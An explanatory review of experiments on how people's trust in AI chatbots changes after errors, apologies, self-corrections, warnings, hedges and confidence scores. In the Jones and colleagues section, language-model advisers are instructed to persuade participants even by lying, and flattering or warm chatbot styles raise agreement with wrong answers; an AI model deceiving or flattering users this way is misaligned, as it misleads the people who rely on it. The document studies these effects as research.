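Dreyfuss and Raux's third experiment measured whether people returned to Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an existing answer that people have checked, so it does not invent facts, but it sometimes gives a good answer to a different question.

A parent who asks for the best brand of car seat may get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake. The researchers collected five pairs of real conversations like these. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as about equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one mistake than the other.

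Another 905 people, who were all parents, expecting a child or trying to have one, then read five conversations each. The answers were useful in the first three conversations and useless in the last two. Of these people, 451 read the more reasonable useless answers and 454 read the stranger ones.

Trust fell 75% more after the strange answers than after the reasonable ones. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it.

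The 10-point difference in choices is good evidence that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. The result for later use is much less certain, because those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people. It is still valuable, since hardly any other experiment on AI errors has followed participants after they left.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strange answers should not have lowered trust further, because Dewey's measure of similarity differs from a person's. Users had no way of knowing this. The result also fits expectation violation, because an answer about baby food surprises someone who asked about car seats more than one closer to the topic would.

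### An experiment in which easy errors did no extra harm

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

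Participants then wrote instructions for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool carry them out. A successful diagram paid $0.50. For each task the computer drew a random price, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid for someone who only wants to maximise their expected winnings is

$$\text{bid} = \$0.50 \times \text{estimated chance of success}$$

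Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so more errors meant less reliance, as expected. But the difference between average bids after errors on simple diagrams ($0.23) and complex ones ($0.25) was not statistically significant.

People reacted less to the number of errors than the evidence warranted. Taken literally, the formula implies that they put the chance of success at 54% after seeing one error and 42% after five, while the tool's success rates in the demonstration were 90% and 50%. Participants may have bid low even if they trusted the tool, because they were cautious or doubted their own ability to write good instructions. Still, a 40-point difference in accuracy lowered the implied estimate by only 12 points, which doesn't look like the abrupt rejection that "algorithm aversion" suggests.

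### Why the results on easy errors differ

The maths and diagram experiments may conflict less than they seem to. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, an easy failure lowered people's estimates by about 5 points more than a hard one. With a $0.50 prize, 5 points are worth about 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and their result is compatible with a true difference of 3 cents, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the maths experiment.

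Their tasks also differed less in difficulty than the maths problems, which ranged from ones that nearly everybody solved to ones that most people failed. Almost anyone can draw seven boxes with a fork, even if it takes longer than drawing three in a row. Under the ability model, a smaller difference in difficulty should have a smaller effect.

Anthis and colleagues put more weight on how clearly people could see the pattern. Their participants watched the diagrams in order of difficulty and then read a summary of the results, so they could learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams and succeeded on complex ones. Those who learned this would bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones, so the average bid might not change. In the maths experiment, people saw a single result and had to guess the rest.

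If this explanation is right, the kind of error should matter most when there has been only one, because users can't yet see a pattern. The gap between simple and complex diagrams was 2 cents after one error and 1 cent after several. That fits the explanation, but the difference between the gaps was far too small to be reliable, so the explanation remains plausible but largely untested.

Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five errors on simple diagrams lowered bids significantly more than five errors on complex ones. There was no such effect among people who followed AI more closely, perhaps because they had already heard that it fails at easy things. Dreyfuss and Raux ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024, when fewer people would have known this than now. But the pattern comes from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons,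 so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

How trust was measured may also explain part of the conflict. Participants in the diagram study also rated, before and after the task, how useful they expected AI to be to them, and errors on simple diagrams did lower this rating more. An error can lower someone's opinion of AI without making them much less willing to pay for it.

A difference in the errors themselves explains the 10-point effect in the parenting experiment better than any of these explanations. An answer about baby food suggests that the chatbot didn't understand the question, whereas a badly drawn diagram shows that the tool failed at a task. Users may reasonably worry more about a misunderstood question than about a slip on an easy problem.

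### A shopping assistant's errors

*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment that Sayyed Khawar Abbas and two colleagues published in August 2026 in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research*. They first interviewed 25 consumers who had come across AI errors while shopping online. Then 590 people in 15 European countries each read a scenario in which an AI assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with a hallucination.

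Participants who read about the hallucination gave an average rating of 4.48 for how badly the assistant had violated their expectations, compared with 2.18 for the others. The difference is large, but it mostly confirms that people notice a false recommendation.

The researchers then modelled how the reaction might lead to lost business. People who felt more let down were more sceptical, rated the assistant as less competent and adjusted their trust more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less willing to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and more likely to say they would criticise it to others. Once the model included the change in trust, the error had no significant direct effect on these intentions.

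This result fits the idea that errors drive customers away by reducing trust, but doesn't establish it, because the researchers randomly assigned the error, not the loss of trust. Someone annoyed by the scenario might report less trust and less interest in buying without one causing the other.

Some participants also read a notice meant to make the system more transparent, but it did not significantly reduce how much the error violated their expectations. In the interviews, people generally wanted the company to fix the cause of the error and found apologies less useful.

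The scenario was also the least realistic test of reliance among these experiments, because nobody used an assistant or bought anything. The other experiments have a related weakness, because nobody in them asked an AI a question of their own, discovered that the answer was wrong and then decided whether to ask again. Parents read other people's conversations with Dewey, and participants in the diagram study saw the results of their instructions only at the end. Someone who has acted on a wrong answer might lose more trust than an observer, or less if they blame themselves for asking badly.

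### Timing and severity

A user who sees an error early has no good experience to weigh against it, while an error at the end of a session is fresher in memory. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by showing 14 images and a simulated classifier's verdicts to 364 people. In most groups, the classifier flagged one harmless image as a threat at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. A control group saw no errors.

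Participants imagined they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. The researchers also varied how severe the classifier's mistake was, using images that 117 other people had rated beforehand. Everyone rated their trust in the classifier after the last image.

Freel and colleagues found that trust depended on accuracy and on the timing and severity of the error. The order of the images could influence trust, especially in the lower-risk social media setting. The researchers warn that a company could raise trust by arranging for a session to end well, without improving its product.

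The ability model does not easily explain an effect of timing, because one error in 14 is the same evidence wherever it comes. Memory is a more likely explanation. But the participants who saw the error last also rated their trust immediately afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether a late error would still matter more the next day. The experiment also divided people into 16 groups of about 23, which is too few people per group to estimate precisely how timing, severity and setting combine.

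Freel and colleagues review earlier robot studies with conflicting results on when a failure reduces trust most. In one, a failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than one at the start or in the middle. In another, Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors did more damage at the beginning. They also found that trust fell most after errors with severe consequences, while other researchers have proposed that any noticeable error does about the same harm. In older research on automation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people kept relying on an engine monitor even after it had failed in a simulated catastrophe.

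Timing could have affected the other experiments too. Dewey's two useless answers came last, just before participants chose between the chatbot and the articles. The order was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. But it may have made both groups less willing to choose the chatbot than parents who see the same errors early and then get weeks of useful answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues put all their errors after the tenth question, so they did not test what happens when a system is confidently wrong from the start.

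## Experiments in which the errors are not pointed out

Participants usually trust an AI less after an experiment reveals its errors. For example, their bets fell after it gave confidently wrong answers. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question has to notice errors without help, and readers are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much pointing out the errors matters, because they tested people both with and without telling them the correct answers.

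### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard. It falls, but only 19% of people in a pilot test got this right. On average, participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

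Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each. The advisor was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. For each question, the researchers gave it an answer to defend and told it to be as persuasive as possible, even if that meant lying. In the first four conversations, its answers were always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

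Some people would switch even without being persuaded. If c is a participant's initial confidence, from 0 to 1, the researchers put the chance of this at

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

People who were completely unsure would switch half the time, and people who were certain would never switch. In Experiment 1, initial confidence on the fifth question averaged 21%, so about 40% of people would switch by chance.

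The table shows how many participants switched in the fifth conversation, grouped by the adviser's record in the first four. "Feedback" means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Initial confidence on fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
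| 2 | 128 students | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | High | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | High | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 online adults | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When participants received feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Still, 61% followed the always-wrong adviser in Experiment 1, significantly more than the roughly 40% expected by chance. In Experiment 3, participants had answered the fifth question correctly with about 95% confidence. Only 21% gave up their answer for an adviser that had always been wrong, which was not significantly more than the 3% expected by chance.

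Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of participants and the consistently right one 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. Groups of about 50 people are too small to rule out a modest advantage for the better adviser, perhaps ten percentage points. But with feedback, which the researchers assigned at random, the advantage was 46 points.

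Feedback can also do harm. The adviser in Experiment 3 was always wrong in the fifth conversation, so anyone who followed it gave up a correct answer. Among participants whose adviser had been right in the first four conversations, 67% of those who had received feedback followed the wrong advice, compared with 38% of those who had not. Confirming that the adviser had been right apparently left people less prepared for its first error.

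The conversations also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Experiment 1, participants' average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who answered it correctly went from 51% to 47%.

### Noticing errors without distrusting the adviser

Participants noticed some of the errors. In the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, before anyone had received feedback, participants who disagreed with the adviser accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Yet in Experiment 2, people who had rejected some of the false answers followed the adviser on the fifth question as readily as everyone else.

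Participants' ratings reflected the adviser's accuracy slightly more than their choices did. In Experiment 2, participants rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things, giving the consistently right adviser an average of 3.0 out of 7 and the consistently wrong one 4.0. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

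How well people resisted false answers also depended on their initial confidence. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimate that right answers were 17 points more persuasive than wrong ones for people who were 90% confident in their original answer. For those who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those high-confidence answers were wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade in those subjects.

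Some earlier studies found that people could judge an adviser without feedback. One clue is whether the adviser agrees with them. If someone is usually right when they feel sure, an adviser who confidently agrees with them is probably good. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions that participants got wrong about half the time and having the adviser agree with half of their answers. Ordinary users may therefore be somewhat better than these participants at recognising a bad chatbot, at least on subjects they know.

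### Whether trust starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In Experiment 4, participants sided with the AI in 83% of first disagreements, before it had any record. After it had given four right answers, they did so in 90%, not a significant increase. In Experiment 1, participants sided with the always-wrong adviser in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, as they learned of its errors.

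The evidence that people can lose trust is stronger than the evidence that they do not gain it. A figure that starts at 83% has little room to rise. In Experiment 3, where people were harder to persuade, feedback on a good record seems to have increased reliance considerably. For Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only first conversations in which the adviser's answers were right about as often as in the fifth. In that comparison, a good record raised agreement with the AI from 74% to 90%.

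It is also unclear how much of the early agreement came from trust in the AI. Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and only read a message from "the LLM Assistant" stating an answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. If people had believed whatever an AI told them, the message alone should have persuaded more of them, so the conversations probably worked largely because the arguments sounded good.

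### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, some participants discussed the questions with another participant instead of an AI. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time.

The human advisers were not experts, and they had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. So the result is weak evidence of how people would choose between a chatbot and a doctor.

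A good record helped the AI much more than it helped humans. In the fifth conversation, 51% of participants followed a human who had always been right and 45% followed one who had been right half the time. For the AI, the figures were 90% and 55%.

Errors also reduced agreement with the AI more than agreement with humans. When advisers were right half the time, agreement with the AI fell from 74% in first disagreements to 55% in the fifth conversation, while agreement with humans fell from 50% to 45%. Agreement with the AI started higher and was still higher at the end, so the larger drop may not be algorithm aversion, although it looks like it.

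### Deliberate errors and unpaid students

Real chatbots are rarely instructed to defend a false answer no matter what. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake may admit it when the user objects, and even the GPT-4.5 adviser sometimes conceded. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but the model was told to argue for day 5, and it conceded in 54% of conversations. In disagreements across the experiments, AI advisers persuaded 8% of participants when the adviser conceded and 71% when it did not. But GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had removed the two questions that produced the most concessions.

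A chatbot that is always wrong is also unrealistic. The adviser that was right half the time is closer to how a real product performs on hard questions, and without feedback it was just as persuasive as the other two.

All the participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university. Those in the fourth were adults recruited online, and they all received feedback, so the finding that people do not adjust without it comes only from the students. Nobody earned more for answering correctly, so some may have accepted the adviser's answer because they did not care much about the question.

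Other experiments have paid people for accuracy. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some of the problems incorrectly. Across three experiments, the 1,372 participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered accuracy by 15 when they were wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

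Their third experiment had 450 participants. Half could earn 20-cent bonuses and learned immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the bonuses and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Since the same people received both, the experiment cannot show which helped.

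Paying people for accuracy without giving them feedback seems to help less. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and deliberately used a model that was usually wrong about them. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy was 27% without the AI and 9% with it. The share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. Among people using the AI, payment raised accuracy only to 16% and the share willing to say "I don't know" only to 8%. Feedback may therefore account for much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

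### When users can check the answer

Participants in the adviser experiments were not allowed to look anything up, but chatbot users usually can. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and let them use any source they liked. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

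The errors were also more natural than those in the adviser experiments. The researchers chose questions that real chatbots tended to get wrong and collected the wrong answers from GPT-4.1. For example, the model named Asian elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the right answer was bottlenose dolphins.

Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. 82 participants visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and one wrote that they used ChatGPT all day and "kind of blindly trust it". Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people brought to the task, but they measured it afterwards. Some participants may have trusted chatbots less because checking had revealed errors.

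Agreement with the chatbot did not fall significantly over the six questions, even though half its answers were wrong. Six questions may be too few to detect a small decline, but people who could search the web apparently did not quickly learn to reject the chatbot's answers.

Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate either. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources were misleading or contradicted one another. Checking a registration deadline on an official website should work better. People who consulted other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more tools than on their other questions. People who seek a second AI's opinion may therefore already be more accurate.

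For about half the participants, the chatbot had a warm style. It gave the same answers, but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. In the researchers' statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. That would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect when it was right was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people agree with the chatbot more often whether it is right or wrong. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Similarly, in the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, AI advisers that flattered participants in their first message were more likely to persuade them, though the researchers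 did not assign flattery at random.

### Searching for faults

People can also test a chatbot before they rely on it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Across 551 conversations, participants mostly tried topics from their everyday use and often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

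It is reasonable for users to trust a chatbot somewhat more after looking for faults and finding none, but only if their search would probably have found a fault that was there. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be sound or seriously flawed, and that their questions would expose a problem in 20% of flawed chatbots and 2% of sound ones. If they find no problem, the chance that the chatbot is sound rises only from 50% to 55%.

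The participants' searches were probably weak tests of this kind. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* explains that people often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still have subtler biases that users would not think to test for. Users also took a professional tone, quick replies and citations as signs of reliability.

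Greater trust after finding a problem is harder to justify. Participants may have expected something worse, or the chatbot may have been useful enough in the rest of the conversation to outweigh the fault. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that people relied heavily on how well the chatbot performed and how useful it seemed. They also found that participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start flagged fewer problems, even though these participants most needed a warning.

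### Why users seldom get timely feedback

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why clear, immediate feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. People usually ask a chatbot about things they do not know, so it is hard for them to recognise a wrong answer. The consequences may also come much later. Someone who follows bad dietary or financial advice may not find out for years, and by then may not connect the result with the chatbot.

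Even a result that comes quickly can be ambiguous. If a chatbot helps with a job application and the applicant is rejected, the advice may have been bad or another candidate may have been better. Some questions never get a definite answer, such as whether a friend meant to be rude. Programming is a partial exception because a crash makes an error obvious at once, though a program that runs can still give wrong results.

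Many users could find out whether an answer is right by checking it, but choose not to. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, people often verified answers that mattered to them personally or professionally but typically accepted answers to everyday questions. Users may also scrutinize work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that when Claude produced a document, app or similar product, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in other conversations, and 3.1 points less likely to ask it to explain its reasoning.

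When users do get feedback, it is rarely as authoritative as an experimenter revealing the correct answer. A user who finds a website that contradicts the chatbot still has to decide which is wrong.

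## Experiments on restoring trust and correcting it

After an embarrassing error, a company usually wants to regain its users' trust. Users are better off with calibrated trust, which may be lower than the trust they had before. Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of a user's questions correctly. The user thought the figure was 90%, then caught an error and now thinks it is 50%. An apology that raises the user's estimate back to 90% fully restores trust, including the overtrust. An apology that raises it to 70% makes the estimate accurate but looks like a partial failure to the company. A study that measures only how much trust rises will rank the first apology above the second.

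### Apologies

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a rote apology that was just "I'm sorry", an empathic one that dwelt on the trouble the error might have caused, and an explanatory one that gave a reason for the error. In short scripted conversations, a chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong, invented a citation, or suggested nursing and teaching to a woman who had said she liked solving problems in a team. It then apologised and fixed the mistake. For each conversation, 162 people chose between pairs of apologies.

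Participants preferred explanations overall and after the wrong reservation time, but preferred empathy after the biased career advice. After the invented citation, none of the differences was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented citation than after the wrong reservation time.

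The content of the explanations may account for this. The chatbot attributed the reservation error to a difference in time zones, which sounds like a one-time mistake. It attributed the invented citation to generating text from patterns in its training data without checking facts. A user who understands that explanation should expect more invented citations. An honest explanation of a hallucination can therefore lower trust for good reason.

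Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people liked but not how much they trusted the chatbot afterwards, and every version included an apology and a successful fix. The results can help a company choose how to apologise, but they don't show that apologising restores trust.

### Self-correction

Sen and Lee (2026) measured trust in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*. Their participants spent about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot that made small talk, described its favourite food and made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry later corrected the statement, depending on the group. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people but, judging by their statistics, analysed about 102.

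Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the webpage did. The gaps in perceived expertise were about as large, roughly 0.6 standard deviations. All three corrections reduced the false belief by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that self-correction left Drew with more credibility than the alternatives did. Nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error came to light, and every group saw a correction, so self-correction may still have reduced trust in Drew.

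It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved, because the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. A chatbot that reliably catches its own errors is more useful than one that does not, and one participant concluded roughly this, writing that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But a company could use the same script to win trust for a chatbot that catches one error in fifty. Real chatbots also have to notice the error first, which ChatGPT's voice mode failed to do in Husk's clip.

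Participants who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more when Drew delivered the correction, but not when the webpage or Dr. Kerry did. This result is tentative because each group had about 34 people. Rapport may also have made the initial false statement more convincing. One participant in the webpage group thought Drew seemed credible "because he was so pleasant".

### Repeated errors

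Both experiments dealt with a single error per conversation. For repeated errors, Sen and Lee cite a robot study by Esterwood and Robert, in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after several failures. We would expect this if people learn from experience, since a second failure is evidence against the promise that followed the first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, point to evidence that the effect of a repair also depends partly on people's individual attitudes.

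Showing people that a system has improved seems to restore trust better than promising improvement. Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Pareek and colleagues on AI-assisted decisions, in which trust rose above its starting level after people saw that the AI had improved. Of these repairs, only this one clearly serves both the company and the user, because a more accurate system deserves more trust.

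### When a warning leaves users worse off

Other measures aim to correct trust rather than restore it, usually by making users more careful, which is not always an improvement. For example, a user who accepts every answer from the assistant that gets 70 of 100 right might, after a warning, accept only 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The user then accepts a third fewer wrong answers, which a company could report as an improvement, but also rejects 20 right ones.

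But the warning has cost the user 20 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth w and acting on a wrong one costs c, the user's position changes by

$$10c - 20w$$

which is positive only if c is more than twice w. A wrong registration deadline probably costs a voter far more than that, but a wrong answer about a film probably doesn't.

This calculation assumes that a rejected answer is worth nothing. A user who looks up the rejected answers on a reliable website loses only some time. A user who relies on their own judgment, and is right half the time, ends up with 65 correct answers instead of 70. The warning has mostly made this user accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. It has barely improved their ability to tell the two apart, since they still accept 71% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones.

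### Standing warnings

The simplest measure is a fixed notice, such as ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested such a notice alongside two other measures. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

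The notice reminded participants to verify the advice, because the chatbot might not know everything about their situation. A second group saw highlighting on passages where the model had been unsure, and a third saw an argument for an answer without the answer itself. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
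|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a standing warning | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain passages highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% |

The standing warning did best. It widened the gap between the rates for right and wrong advice from 10 points to 27 and was the only measure that significantly improved their ratio.

This result is surprising because the same notice appeared with both right and wrong advice. People who saw it spent hardly any more time on the advice than those who did not, which suggests that it did not help by making them think harder. The notice also brought no significant improvement on the jars. The surprising result may well be due to chance, because it was the only significant one (p = 0.04) among the twelve comparisons Bo and colleagues made of this ratio. They do cite a classroom study in which a notice made students rely less on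 wrong guidance from a language model.

Even if the effect is real, it may not last. Participants saw the notice at most four times. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a permanent notice, as hospital staff and others do with repeated false alarms. They suggest showing warnings only where errors are especially likely.

### Highlighted passages

Highlighting is more specific than a standing warning because it marks which parts of an answer to doubt. Bo and colleagues coloured words red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%.

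On the logic questions, highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14. The second drop was not statistically significant, but it is too large to ignore. If 70 of every 100 disputed answers were right, participants would reject about ten more right answers and about five more wrong ones, nearly the same poor trade-off as in the worked example. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice, although the text was the same.

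One likely problem is that the colours showed the model's confidence in each word rather than in the claim. When "large" and "big" both fit, each can get a low probability even if the model's confidence in the fact is high. Participants learned that the colours meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had calculated it. Highlighting based on the chance that a claim is false might work better. Bo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which highlighting reduced overreliance when people searched for information.

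Leaving out the answer had a similar drawback. In the jar task, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. The share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Some people probably decided the calculation was not worth the effort.

### Hedged wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people rely less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it hedges. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".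 In a third, none of the answers were hedged.

| Group | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 89% | 67% | 64% |
| Impersonal hedges | 89% | 60% | 68% |
| First-person hedges | 90% | 52% | 73% |
| No AI | – | – | 74% |

First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points without reducing acceptance of right ones, which is much better than lowering trust in all answers. These separate results for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain. The improvement in overall accuracy was significant for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones. Participants without the AI did slightly better still, but only because this AI was wrong half the time.

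The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. If hedges followed the model's confidence, as in the rule Steyvers and colleagues simulated, users would also know which answers to check first.

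First-person hedges seem to have made people warier in general. Participants who saw them accepted unhedged wrong answers 56% of the time, compared with 67% in the group that never saw hedges.

The hedges also lowered participants' intention to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but hardly changed their ratings of its trustworthiness. Impersonal hedges did not lower this intention, but they also helped less. A company that chose its wording only by customers' intention to use the system would therefore choose a version that helps users less.

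*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that how often people relied on an answer varied greatly with its exact opening phrase. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

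The drop to 4% is a problem for any simple rule about hedging. A model that is 60% sure of an answer could honestly write "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and almost nobody would use the answer, even though it is more likely right than wrong. Reactions are much milder in other settings. In the experiment on displayed reasoning by Sun and colleagues, people still accepted most answers after a sentence expressing doubt. Developers can't assume that a phrase will lower trust by the right amount without testing it in their own product.

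### Numerical confidence

A percentage is more precise than a hedge, and it can help people a lot if it matches accuracy as closely as it did in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues.

Li, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested AI confidence scores that were systematically too high or too low. They asked 252 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After a first guess, participants saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could change their guess. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

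The researchers helped half of the participants judge the scores by telling them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither and, for each of ten practice photos, whether the answer was right. The other half practised without this information. The table shows the results for the next 30 photos, on which nobody received feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Help in judging the scores | AI's answer adopted after disagreement | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
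|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (too high) | No | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 46% | 8.0 points |
| 70% (matched) | No | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (matched) | Yes | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 60% (too low) | No | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 45% | 7.0 points |

Without help, only 26% of people using the overconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too high, while 64% thought it was about right. This group followed the AI too often, and people using the underconfident AI followed it too rarely. Both groups' accuracy improved significantly less than that of people who saw confidence scores that matched the AI's accuracy.

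The experiment shows that an error of ten points in average confidence can reduce the benefit users get from the AI by about two fifths. Every group saw a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether a score is better than none.

### Telling users about miscalibration

When given information to help them, 74% of participants recognised that the AI was overconfident, but this hardly improved their results. They adopted the AI's answer in 46% of disagreements, compared with 70% without the information, and their gain in accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. They went from trusting the AI too much to using it too little. Compared with people who got the same information but saw confidence scores that matched the AI's accuracy, they ignored more of its right answers and did not follow significantly fewer of its wrong ones.

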